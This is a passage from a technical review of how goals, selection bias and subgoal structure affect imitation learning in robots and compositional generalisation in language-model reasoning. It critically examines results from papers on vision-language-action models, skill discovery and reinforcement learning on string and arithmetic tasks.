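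Now suppose that the goal is a cause, so drivers choose an exit first and then do whatever gets them there. The left exit is the goal for 80% of drivers who start on the left and 20% of those who start on the right. This produces the same four probabilities, and a clone that sees the lane and the intended exit learns the same policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that cloning works when the clone has every input that the drivers used, as it does here.

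Both graphs therefore predict a 100% success rate for exits in the recordings, even after the starting lanes change. If the policy succeeds, an engineer learns that it needs both inputs, but not whether the exit caused the action or the action caused the exit. If nobody recorded the exits, neither graph helps, and the clone performs as badly as the one without access to the signal in the button example.

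### When the situation gives the goal away

A policy can also learn to ignore a goal that it receives as an input. Suppose every recorded driver in the left lane took the left exit and every driver in the right lane took the right exit. None of them changed lanes, so a policy that always stays in its lane, whatever its goal, fits the recordings perfectly. The recordings include both lanes and both exits, but no driver going from the left lane to the right exit. Given that task, the policy will probably stay in the left lane.

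Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, argue that many robot datasets have this problem because operators repeat one task in each scene. They study vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Let v be the image and ℓ the instruction. By Bayes' rule,

π(a|v,ℓ) = p(a|v) · p(ℓ|a,v) / p(ℓ|v).

This is the selection formula again, although here the operator receives the instruction before acting. If the image alone reveals the instruction, the last two factors are equal and cancel, leaving p(a|v), a policy that ignores the instruction. More generally, given the image, the information shared by the instruction and the action is at most the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. In the original motorway data, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the exit remain once the lane is known, but none remain if every driver takes the exit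 of their own lane.

Lian and colleagues trained a model without instructions and tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks. In three of LIBERO's four task sets, each scene has only one task, and the model succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for a model that received instructions. In the fourth set, where the same scene can appear with different tasks, the model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of trials and the model with instructions in 97.4%. A high success rate on the first three sets is therefore weak evidence that a robot follows instructions.

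The proposed remedy adds a training objective that rewards actions from which the instruction can be inferred. On a separate benchmark, SimplerEnv, it raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5%. In principle, the objective cannot help if every scene in the data has only one instruction, so the improvement probably depends on the scenes that have more than one.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested instructions that conflict with the scene by leaving the scene unchanged but asking the robot for a different object that it could see and reach. All the objects had appeared in the training data. In simulation, four recent models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models were also tested on real robots. One completed the task with the original object in 74.2% of trials and with the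 requested one in 5.8%, and the other did so in 90.8% and 3.3%.

The instruction still affected these models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence, one model's success at the original task in the same simulated scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. A simple classifier could also identify the requested object from the models' internal activity. The models therefore encoded the new goal, but it rarely determined which object they picked up. This case is less clear-cut than the motorway example, where the policy can ignore the exit without any loss.

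### Joining pieces of different recordings

Recordings may contain every step of a new task even though no single recording contains them all. Suppose some cars move from the left lane to the right lane and then stop at a service area, while others start in the right lane and take the right exit. The recordings show both steps needed to get from the left lane to the right exit, but no car makes the whole trip.

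*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) explains why a goal-conditioned clone may still fail. The clone trains on states and goals from the same recording, so its training data never pair "left lane" with "right exit". More recordings of the same kind would not add that pair, and the usual guarantees for supervised learning cover only pairs from the training distribution. In the paper's experiments, two standard methods failed to combine parts of different recordings even with abundant data. The paper also reports that popular benchmarks meant to test this ability contained pairs that researchers had assumed were missing.

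They solve this by giving recordings new goals. The first group of cars reached the right lane, and cars from the second group went from there to the right exit, so the engineer can relabel the first group's lane change as a step towards the right exit. Across ten simulated environments, this kind of relabelling improved performance on unseen pairs by up to 2.5 times. The method needs a reliable way to tell when two recordings pass through nearly the same state.

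Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, instead change how the policy represents states. They train it to predict states that come much later in a recording, so that a place and the places reachable from it get similar representations. The policy then represents "take the right exit" much like "get into the right lane", which it has already learned to do. On average, this method outperformed the others they tested on a set of difficult simulated tasks.

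### An exit that nobody recorded

Finally, suppose the archive contains only cars that took the left exit. Six in seven started in the left lane and stayed there, and the rest started in the right lane and moved left. A clone trained on these recordings always ends up in the left lane. If the engineer asks for the right exit, the clone fails whichever lane it starts in. Adding a goal input doesn't help, because it would have had the same value throughout training.

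The selection formula seems to offer a solution, which is to keep the base behaviour and swap the goal:

π(a|s,right) ∝ π0(a|s) · p(right|s,a).

This requires the chance of reaching the right exit for each combination of lane and action:

| Start and action | In the left-exit data? | True chance of the right exit |
|---|---|---|
| Left lane, stay | Yes | 0 |
| Left lane, change | No | 1 |
| Right lane, stay | No | 1 |
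| Right lane, change | Yes | 0 |

The two missing combinations are the ones that lead to the right exit. If the engineer knows where the lanes lead, perhaps from a map or a simulator, the formula gives the correct policy. The engineer can't learn this from the recordings alone. On a second motorway, the right exit might be closed, so every car leaves on the left whatever its driver does. If six in seven cars started in the left lane and stayed there, and the rest started in the right lane and changed, the recordings would be identical to those from the first motorway, but no policy could reach the right exit.

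Even the two recorded combinations are less certain than they look, because a filtered archive omits the times when an action failed, as it did with the robot's grip.

The archive is also missing the base behaviour, π0. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, give conditions for recovering a distribution from selected data. *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) summarises one of them, which is that the distribution of Y given X is recoverable only if Y is independent of selection once X is known. Here X is the lane and Y is the action. For cars in the left lane, the action decides whether the trip enters the archive, so the condition fails. The archive shows these drivers staying every time, although they actually stay 80% of the time. An engineer who used the archive's frequencies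 as π0 would get a probability of zero for the lane change that the new task requires.

In this example, it's enough to know that drivers sometimes take each action, because only one action in each lane leads to the right exit. If drivers could change lane either early or late, the formula would also depend on how common each was.

If an editor discarded the trips to the right-hand exit, the engineer can ask for them back. If drivers went left because someone told them to, no such trips exist, but the engineer could collect some by telling drivers to go right.

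An engineer might hope to avoid learning what actions do by training one policy on many goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is impossible for a broad class of tasks with several steps. Any agent that reliably achieves enough different sequences of goals has a policy from which one can work out the environment's transition probabilities. Their method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observes which it pursues, since a competent agent picks the likelier one. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

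√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the largest number of subgoals in a sequence and δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. For n = 51, δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

The original proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

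The theorem doesn't apply to the motorway example, where the goal is only one action away. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for such goals without its policy containing any useful information about the transition probabilities. If a policy stays in the left lane when asked for the left exit, we can infer only that staying is at least as good as changing lanes, not whether staying works every time or one time in ten.

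For longer tasks, an agent has to get the knowledge it needs from its training data. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random behaviour, which eventually includes every action. Demonstrations of a single goal cover a much narrower range of actions. Qiu and colleagues avoid the hardest case by assuming that new tasks use the same subtasks as the old ones. In their kitchen experiments, for example, the robot has to combine familiar subtasks in new ways.

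## Extracting subgoals from demonstrations and reusing them

To recombine familiar subtasks, a robot first needs its training recordings divided into subtasks, but demonstrations seldom come with the divisions marked. Researchers call the problem of finding the divisions skill discovery or option discovery. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) write in their overview of the field, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, that it is still unclear what makes one division better than another. A good division can help a learner explore and adapt to new tasks, but one that doesn't suit the problem can slow learning. Qiu and colleagues argue that the division should follow the process that generated the data, which they take to be selection.

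### What counts as a subtask

Their definition builds on the option, a standard way of representing behaviour in reinforcement learning. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy, and a rule for when it stops. For example, the option "walk to the door" might start anywhere in the house and stop at the door.

Qiu and colleagues define subtasks as the smallest set of options that meets two conditions:

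- Every stretch of the recordings comes from one of the options.
- If demonstrators follow different policies in the same state, those policies belong to different options.

If some drivers turn left at a crossroads and others turn right, the second condition requires two subtasks. Asking for the smallest set is meant to prevent the opposite error of splitting behaviour into many one-step options.

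The definition applies whether the subgoal causes the action or results from it. It also requires policies to be nearly deterministic. Otherwise, a single policy that turns left half the time could generate every recording at the crossroads, and one subtask would be enough.

Even with deterministic policies, the smallest set can be too coarse. Suppose a robot has recordings of two tasks: moving a kettle and then turning on a burner, and opening a microwave and then turning on the same burner. If the state includes the positions of the kettle and the microwave, the recordings show different actions for the same state only at the start. Two options, one for each whole task, then meet both conditions, and "turn on the burner" is not a subtask. (The definition also limits how long a stretch can be, but one option can cover several stretches in a row.) Jiang, Liu and colleagues point out in *Learning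 Options via Compression* (2022) that a separate skill for each whole recording reproduces the data perfectly but helps little on new tasks.

### Writing recordings as repeated patterns

In practice, Qiu and colleagues look for patterns of states and actions that recur in the recordings. They use sequential non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by combining smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

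X ≈ O * H

- X is the data. It has a column for each time step and a row for each component of the state and the action.
- O contains J patterns. Each is a short table with the same rows as X and at most L columns.
- H shows when the patterns start. It has a row for each pattern and a column for each time step, with a 1 where the pattern starts and a 0 elsewhere.

The star stands for convolution, which places a copy of a pattern at each of its starts and adds up any copies that overlap. The reconstructed value of component d at time t is

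X̃(d,t) = Σⱼ Σₗ O(d,j,l) · H(j,t−l),

where j is the pattern and l, which runs from 0 to L − 1, is the number of steps since it started.

For example, suppose a robot carries parts from a shelf (position 1) to a table (position 2), and at each step either waits (action 1) or moves (action 2). In the "deliver" pattern, it moves from the shelf and then waits at the table, so its positions are 1, 2 and its actions are 2, 1. In the "return" pattern, its positions are 2, 1 and its actions are again 2, 1.

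| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: position | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X: action | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| H: "deliver" starts | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| H: "return" starts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only copy that covers step 2 is the "deliver" that started at step 1. Its second position is 2, so the reconstructed position is 2. Two patterns and three starts reproduce the whole recording. (The real method first rescales all values to between 0 and 1.)

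A pattern is a fixed sequence, whereas an option contains a policy that can respond to different states. In the motorway example, one simple policy leads to the left exit from either lane, but cars following it produce two different sequences. The factorisation would therefore need two patterns for a single goal.

The factorisation doesn't assume selection either. It computes the states and actions from the start times, as if a hidden variable caused both. Qiu and colleagues adapted it from methods for separating sound sources and for finding repeated sequences in neuroscience data.

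### Three penalties and the update loop

Many combinations of patterns and starts can reproduce the same recording. In the robot example, four one-step patterns would also work, but they would need six starts instead of three. Qiu and colleagues therefore minimise the squared reconstruction error plus three penalties:

- The binary penalty adds (h(1 − h))² for each entry h of H. It is zero when h is 0 or 1 and largest when h is 0.5. It is needed because the optimisation works with continuous numbers.
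- The sparsity penalty adds up all the entries of H, which favours three starts over six.
- The similarity penalty grows when one pattern fits the data at times when another is in use. This discourages patterns that are nearly duplicates.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Rescale the data, and fill O and H with random numbers.
2. Multiply each entry of H by a ratio. The numerator measures how well the pattern, started at that step, matches the data. The denominator measures how well it matches the current reconstruction, plus a correction for the penalties.
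3. Rescale H so that its largest entry is 1, and adjust O to compensate.
4. Update O with a similar ratio.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the improvement is negligible or 300 rounds have passed, then do one final update without the penalties.

Leaving the penalties aside, suppose an entry of H is 0.4, and the pattern's match with the data is 3 while its match with the reconstruction is 2. The new entry is 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6, so the pattern contributes more at that point. As the reconstruction approaches the data, the ratios approach 1 and the entries stop changing. The binary penalty pushes entries above 0.5 up and entries below 0.5 down.

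The update that Qiu and colleagues print in an appendix does not match their sparsity penalty. A penalty on the sum of the entries would add the same amount to every denominator in the update, but the printed correction adds the other patterns' entries at the same time step. Used as printed, the correction would only discourage different patterns from starting together, and would not favour three starts over six.

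### From patterns to a policy

After the factorisation, each time step gets a subgoal label, which records how much each pattern contributes to the reconstruction at that step. A subgoal here is therefore a pattern in progress rather than a place to reach. In the robot example, steps 1 and 2 get the label "deliver".

The policy π(a|s,g) takes the state and the subgoal as inputs. Qiu and colleagues train it with a version of GAIL, in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the demonstrations. In their version, the discriminator takes the state, action and subgoal together as input. The robot practises in the environment of the new task and receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as a demonstration. Training alternates between the two networks.

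While the robot acts, a simple rule chooses its subgoals:

1. Compare the current state with the first state of every pattern, and choose the pattern whose first state is closest.
2. Follow the policy for that subgoal until the state is close to the pattern's last state.
3. Choose the next pattern in the same way.

So the state determines the subgoal, which influences the action. This makes the subgoal more like an intermediate variable than a selection variable, although the policy also receives the state directly.

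The rule can also fail at the crossroads that motivated the definition. If "turn left" and "turn right" both start at the crossroads, their first states are equally close, so the robot can't use closeness to choose between them. A subgoal can determine which way the robot turns only if the robot adopted it earlier and is still pursuing it.

Imitation learning methods commonly choose subgoals from the current state. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes a family of methods in which one policy uses the current state to predict where to go and another determines how to get there. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025) likewise trains a controller to choose a skill and a subgoal from the state. It notes that in recordings of people operating robots, the same state can lead to different subgoals, such as grasping an object at different points.

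### Colour patterns and crossing paths

Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the factorisation finds the right boundaries between patterns in the synthetic colour sequences. Precision is the share of reported boundaries that are real, recall is the share of real boundaries that the method finds, and F1 combines the two. They compared their method with VTA, which looks for segments that make the data probable, and LOVE, in which Jiang, Liu and colleagues add a penalty for long descriptions. In Color-3, where every pattern is three steps of one colour, the scores were:

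| | VTA | LOVE | Factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In a second version, where a pattern's colour can depend on the pattern before it, the F1 scores were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.99.

The methods received different inputs. Qiu and colleagues say they copied LOVE's scores from the earlier paper by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, and their VTA scores also match that paper's, including the error margins. Jiang, Liu and colleagues had used sequences of 18 images, each 32 pixels square, with no actions. The new method used 300-step sequences that included the actions and represented the colour as a single noisy number.

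The factorisation also received the number of patterns and their maximum length, both three. Since every pattern is three steps long, a rule that placed a boundary after every third step would score perfectly without using the colours. The length matters most when a pattern repeats, because the colours alone can't show where the boundary falls in a run of six reds.

The factorisation recovered both of the ten-step patterns in Color-10. Qiu and colleagues again supplied the number and length of the patterns, and don't report a boundary score.

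In the Driving data, the yellow and blue paths cross twice. The factorisation split each trajectory at these crossings, giving three segments. The crossings are sensible boundaries because the two tasks are easiest to confuse there.

The number of segments is less informative. The two trajectories shown last about 110 steps, and the maximum pattern length was 40, so each needs at least three patterns. Qiu and colleagues set the number of different patterns to five. They assume the real number is known for best performance and expect an upper estimate to work too, but they don't report how the results change with other values.

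### New combinations in a simulated kitchen

The main test of reuse is a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm moves objects in a set order. Qiu and colleagues trained on two tasks and tested on two others that combine the same subtasks differently:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task 1 | Kettle | Bottom burner | Top burner | Slide cabinet |
| Training task 2 | Microwave | Bottom burner | Top burner | Hinge cabinet |
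| Test task 1 | Kettle | Bottom burner | Top burner | Hinge cabinet |
| Test task 2 | Microwave | Bottom burner | Top burner | Slide cabinet |

A third test has five subtasks: microwave, bottom burner, top burner, slide cabinet and hinge cabinet.

They compared their method with three others that learn subtasks and train against a discriminator: H-AIRL, Directed-Info GAIL and Option-GAIL. They ran each method five times and plotted its average return during training. They report that their method achieved higher returns than all three on both four-subtask tests, and that it could also handle the longer task. They give no table of final returns, so the learning curves support a ranking of the methods better than an estimate of how large the advantage is.

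The test tasks are new sequences, but every pair of consecutive subtasks in the two shorter ones also occurs in training. For example, the robot has seen the kettle followed by the bottom burner in one training task, and the top burner followed by the hinge cabinet in the other. For the longer test, the main text and the appendix differ on the training data. According to the main text, the training tasks stay the same, so moving from the slide cabinet to the hinge cabinet is new. In the appendix, the first training task is bottom burner, top burner, slide cabinet and hinge cabinet, which includes that step.

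The robot also practised each new task for about 8.2 million steps, based on the settings of 2,000 rounds of 4,096 steps, and this matches the length of the learning curves. The experiment therefore shows how well a robot can learn a new combination through practice, not whether it can perform one at the first attempt.

It is also unclear how the robot learned which combination to perform. The printed training procedure takes the patterns and the old demonstrations as inputs, and the reward comes from the discriminator. Suppose the state records where every object is. In test task 1, once the robot has moved the kettle and turned on both burners, the state is the same as in training task 1 before the slide cabinet was opened. The closeness rule would then choose the slide cabinet, but the test requires the hinge cabinet. Perhaps the state includes a description of the target, or the code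 does something the printed procedure omits. If the return counts completed subtasks, a robot that opened the wrong cabinet could still score three out of four.

Qiu and colleagues supplied five as the number of subtasks for the kitchen, but the two training tasks in the table involve six different objects. Five would make sense if the two burners, which always come one after the other, count as one subtask.

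None of the comparisons changed only the assumed causal structure. The new method also differs from its rivals in how it finds subtasks, chooses the next one, and trains. Qiu and colleagues mention that its success may also come from learning the subgoals before the policy, while some rivals train up to five networks at once and can become unstable. A more informative experiment would keep the policy training and the number of subtasks the same and change only the method of finding subtasks. Even that would not reveal the direction of the causal arrow between goal and action.

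### How other methods draw the hidden variable

Qiu and colleagues draw graphs of two earlier methods that they criticise. Both graphs merge the state and the action into one variable caused by the subtask. This hides the fact that, in both methods, the subtask influences the action but cannot change the state directly.

One of the two is *CompILE* (Kipf, Li and colleagues, 2018), which divides a recording into segments and gives each segment a hidden code. The model draws the code at random, independently of the state, and the code and state together determine the action. This is the goal-as-cause structure, g → a ← s. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that in the usual options framework, by contrast, the choice of skill depends on the state.

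The other is *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), one of the methods compared in the kitchen experiments. Its diagram also shows the code as a cause of both the state and the action. In the implementation, however, one network computes the code from the current state and the previous code, and another computes the action from the state and the code. LOVE has nearly the same structure, with an extra variable that marks where a new skill begins.

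| Method | What determines the subtask | What determines the action |
|---|---|---|
| CompILE | Chance | State and subtask |
| Directed-Info GAIL | State and previous subtask | State and subtask |
| LOVE | State and previous subtask | State and subtask |
| Qiu and colleagues, when the robot acts | State, once the previous subtask has ended | State and subtask |

In all four methods, the subtask influences the action, and in the last three, the choice of subtask depends on the state. When choosing actions, the selection-based method therefore uses much the same causal graph as the methods criticised in its paper.

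The choice of graph may also matter less than what a method optimises. Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared two methods, LOVE and VTA, in a simulated grid where an agent picks up objects in a given order. Both methods used the same graph and required skills to last at least three steps during training. The main difference was LOVE's penalty for long descriptions, which raised the F1 score for finding the boundaries between pick-ups from 0.36 to 0.92.

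Better boundaries helped most on longer tasks. The agents had seen demonstrations with three objects. A method called DDO had a boundary score of only 0.35, but its skills did move towards objects, and it learned new three-object tasks about as fast as LOVE. With five objects and a reward for each one, DDO needed more than eight times as much practice as LOVE. When the only reward came after all five, only LOVE succeeded.

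Like the factorisation, CompILE needs information about the number of subtasks. It takes a maximum number of segments for each recording, and Kipf and colleagues describe giving it the correct number as a form of weak supervision. *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) instead infers the number of skills from the demonstrations. In its model, every action in a skill is directed towards a hidden subgoal, which is a region of states. If an obstacle blocks the direct route, a detour can still count as the same skill because it leads to the same region, whereas a factorisation into fixed sequences would probably need a new pattern for the detour.

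No replication of the kitchen results appears to have been published as of late 2026. In the closest successor, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well their procedure finds tasks, but not whether a robot can reuse them.

*How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026) proposes a format for demonstrations given to software agents. For example, making a title bold and setting its size to 36 points takes seven actions, which the format would divide into three named subgoals: select the title, make it bold and change the size. Each subgoal lists what must be true before it starts and what will be true afterwards. The format also marks values such as "36 points" as replaceable, so that an agent can reuse the steps with another size.

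*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) uses interventions to learn which subgoals depend on others. Some subgoals need all of their prerequisites, as making tea needs both hot water and a cup, while others need only one of several. In general, the method can't find every prerequisite of a subgoal, even with interventions.

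## Selection and recombination in language models' reasoning traces

A language model that solves a problem in writing produces a sequence of steps, called a reasoning trace, much like a demonstration. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Kong and colleagues treat a reasoning trace as the product of several layers of selection variables. They use this framework to explain when a language model can recombine familiar steps to solve a new problem, as the kitchen robot had to do with its subtasks.

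### Two stages of training

Developers usually use two stages to train a model to reason. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it to copy worked solutions, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. In reinforcement learning, they give it problems without worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

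The aim of this second stage in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) is to maximise the expected reward E[R(x,y)], where x is a problem, y is the model's own solution, and R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

### Layers of choices

The model has a description of what the problem requires at the top, layers of hidden variables in the middle, and the tokens of the trace at the bottom. The hidden variables select reusable modules. Some modules are skills, which are local operations such as adding two numbers. Others are routing mechanisms, which determine which earlier results an operation receives. For example, when a solver who has derived x = 2y + 1 substitutes this expression into a second equation, the substitution is a skill, and sending the expression to that equation is routing.

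As discussed earlier, the arrows run upwards although the model generates a trace from the top down. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) represents images the same way, with "bicycle" as an effect of how the wheels, frame and handlebars are arranged. The reason is again that this graph needs fewer arrows, but needing fewer arrows isn't evidence about what causes what.

### Recovering the hidden choices from traces

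The identification theorem concerns two versions of the model that produce exactly the same distribution of traces. If both meet certain conditions, their hidden variables must be the same apart from the names of the values. In principle, then, the traces determine which modules exist and how they connect. The main conditions are:

- Every independence in the traces follows from the graph, and so does every pattern in the ranks of their probability tables.
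- Valid traces use only some of the possible combinations of choices. In 58 + 67, once the solver has 8 + 7 = 15, the only valid choice is to write 5 and carry 1.
- Each hidden variable is a function of the variables one level below it, and keeps only the distinctions that help predict the rest of the trace.
- Each hidden variable has a cue, a lower-level variable that feeds into it alone and has more possible values than it does.
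- Different choices have different visible consequences. After 2(x + 3) = 14, the line x + 3 = 7 reveals that the solver divided first, and 2x + 6 = 14 that the solver expanded first.
- No two hidden variables have exactly the same neighbours.

The proof works upwards from the text. Suppose a cue has four possible wordings, but the hidden choice has only two values. With the choice's other inputs held fixed, the wordings fall into two groups. Wordings in the same group give the same predictions about the rest of the solution, and each group corresponds to one value of the hidden choice. After recovering the lowest hidden layer, the analyst can treat it as observed and repeat the argument for the layer above.

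The theorem applies to an analyst with unlimited traces. It doesn't establish that fine-tuning or reinforcement learning carries out this procedure inside a network. Because each hidden variable is a function of what the solver wrote, it corresponds to an achieved goal, not an intended one. The theorem also can't show that upward arrows are correct, because both versions in it have them.

### Local witnesses for new combinations

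A model that has learned every module may still fail if a new problem combines them in an unfamiliar way. Kong and colleagues give a condition under which the modules should work together in the new problem. For each choice the problem requires, some training problem must have contained the exact combination of that choice and all the higher-level choices that directly constrain it. They call this combination a local witness.

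Suppose a step has to join the two previous results and reverse the joined string. The step combines a routing rule (join the results) with a skill (reverse). If this step appeared in training, a new problem can use it in a longer chain. If the training problems included joining and reversing but never reversing a joined string, the step has no witness and the guarantee doesn't apply.

If every local combination that a new problem requires is familiar, the pieces can fit together without contradiction. This conclusion follows almost directly from the premise. Kong and colleagues define compositional generalisation more strictly, as giving every solution to a new problem its correct probability. The witness condition alone doesn't guarantee that a trained model will do this.

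### Solutions that fine-tuning never shows

Fine-tuning data usually contain only some of the valid solutions to each problem, and often just one. Suppose a problem has three valid solutions, and the dataset never includes the third:

| Solution | Full distribution | Truncated distribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Second | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Third | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

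The dataset shows the first solution 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. It would look the same if the third solution didn't exist, so a learner can't tell whether the third solution is hidden or nonexistent, however many examples it receives. The differences between the two distributions add up to 0.80, twice the hidden share of 40%, because the hidden solution loses 0.40 and the visible ones gain a total of 0.40.

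In general, the distance between the full distribution Q* and the truncated distribution Q̃ is

‖Q* − Q̃‖₁ = 2 E[1 − s(p)],

where s(p) is the share of valid solutions to problem p that the dataset reveals, weighted by their probability, and E is the average over problems. If half of the problems hide 40% of their solutions and the rest hide nothing, the distance is 0.40.

This is selection by the collector, and it causes the same problem as the archive that contained only cars taking the left exit. It limits recombination when the only examples of some local combination are in the missing solutions.

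### How reward can reveal them

Reinforcement learning can help because the model writes its own solutions. Suppose a local choice appears in a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, and attempts with that choice succeed more often than the others by Δ. Among successful attempts, the choice is then more common by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(success).

For example, suppose the choice appears in 10% of attempts. Attempts with it succeed 50% of the time, and attempts without it succeed 20% of the time. Overall, 23% of attempts succeed, and the choice appears in about 22% of those. Filtering demonstrations on success has the same effect, except that here the model keeps producing new attempts.

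A model that had copied the truncated dataset perfectly would never write the third solution, so p would be zero and reward could not raise it. The explanation therefore works only if fine-tuning leaves some probability on solutions missing from the dataset.

An experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggests that this can't be taken for granted. They trained a small model on arithmetic with symbols in place of numbers. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. Working backwards suits the second kind. A model fine-tuned only on solutions that work forwards solved 10.7% of the harder problems of this kind before reinforcement learning and 11.0% after. A model fine-tuned on both strategies improved from 27.1% to 94.1%, mostly by learning which strategy suited which problem.

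### The string experiments

Kong and colleagues tested their account on an artificial task used in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The original task has 24 string operations, and Kong and colleagues added 10 routing rules. A problem consists of a short string and an expression such as f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)). The prompt doesn't define the functions, so the model has to learn what each one does from worked solutions. A problem's depth is the number of operations in it.

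They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on correct solutions at depth 3. Starting from this model, they ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single operations or depth-3 combinations, rewarding only a correct final string. They then tested the models on new combinations at depth 4:

| Training | Accuracy at depth 4 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on single operations | 14.8% |
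| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on combinations | 42.6% |

Practising combinations was much more effective, but the comparison doesn't show why. A depth-3 problem uses three operations instead of one and is also closer in length to the test problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that researchers often confuse the ability to form new combinations with the ability to handle longer problems.

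In another comparison, with the length fixed at depth 3, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 83% to 98% on combinations seen in training and from 22% to 55% on new ones. The model therefore learned more than how to continue for an extra step.

Practising combinations had a similar advantage in other tasks. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used operations on data structures, such as inserting items into a search tree. Training on sequences of operations also improved performance on single operations, while training on single operations helped little with sequences. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3%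 after training on the original problems. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that required both.

He and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. They prove that the chance of failing a sequence is at most Cε, where ε is the error rate on single operations and C measures how well the practice covers the situations that arise in full sequences. With ideal coverage, C equals the number of steps, so a 1% error rate means at most a 10% failure rate over ten steps. If one of those situations is ten times rarer during practice than in full sequences, C rises to 100 and the bound becomes 100%, which no longer limits the failure rate.

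### Withholding operations

Kong and colleagues also removed 8 of the 24 operations from reinforcement learning, although fine-tuning had covered all 24. Accuracy fell on problems that used the missing operations. Restoring them as single-operation problems recovered some of the accuracy, but the gain didn't extend well to deeper combinations. Restoring combinations that contained them worked much better. Adding the single-operation problems to fine-tuning instead made almost no difference.

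They found a similar pattern when they withheld a routing rule. Here, restoring shorter combinations helped more than restoring longer ones, perhaps because the rule is easier to pick out in a short problem.

Gaps in fine-tuning also had lasting effects. When fine-tuning omitted four operations and reinforcement learning covered all of them, final accuracy on new depth-3 combinations was 36%, compared with 55% when fine-tuning had omitted none.

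The combinations in a model's training data affect its performance even without reward. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a model 119 text-processing commands individually. They then fine-tuned it on pipelines, in which each command passes its output to the next, but kept 30 of the commands out of these pipelines. The model wrote correct new pipelines 88% of the time when every command had appeared in a training pipeline, 73% when one command had not, and 46% when none of them had.

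### How much the two training sets should overlap

In a further experiment, Kong and colleagues varied the overlap between the combinations used in fine-tuning and those used in reinforcement learning. The overlap made little difference to accuracy on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy was highest when the two sets shared no combinations and lowest when fine-tuning had covered every combination in the reinforcement learning set.

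The researchers attribute this to exploration beyond the fine-tuning data. Coverage may explain some of it, because two separate sets contain more distinct combinations than a set and its subset, unless the researchers adjust the sizes to compensate.

Reinforcement learning can also fail when the problems are too unfamiliar to the model. Shin and colleagues trained a model on chains of one and two string operations, then tried reinforcement learning on chains of five. The model never produced a correct answer, so it received no reward. After brief fine-tuning on five-operation chains, it improved steadily, even though only 77% of the fine-tuning solutions were correct.

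Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning has to include combinations. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a model new combinations of functions it already knew, while training it to predict the next token on the same data did not. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve arithmetic problems with three to five parts only if fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. The results may differ because one model occasionally solved a combination by chance and the other didn't, but neither group tested this.

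### A check on 643 mathematics problems

To look for recombination outside artificial tasks, Kong and colleagues collected solutions to 643 problems from school-level and competition mathematics. The solutions came from two versions of Qwen3-4B. They treat one as the fine-tuned model and the other as the model trained with reinforcement learning. Another language model compiled a list of skills, such as "set up an equation", and converted each solution into a sequence of them.

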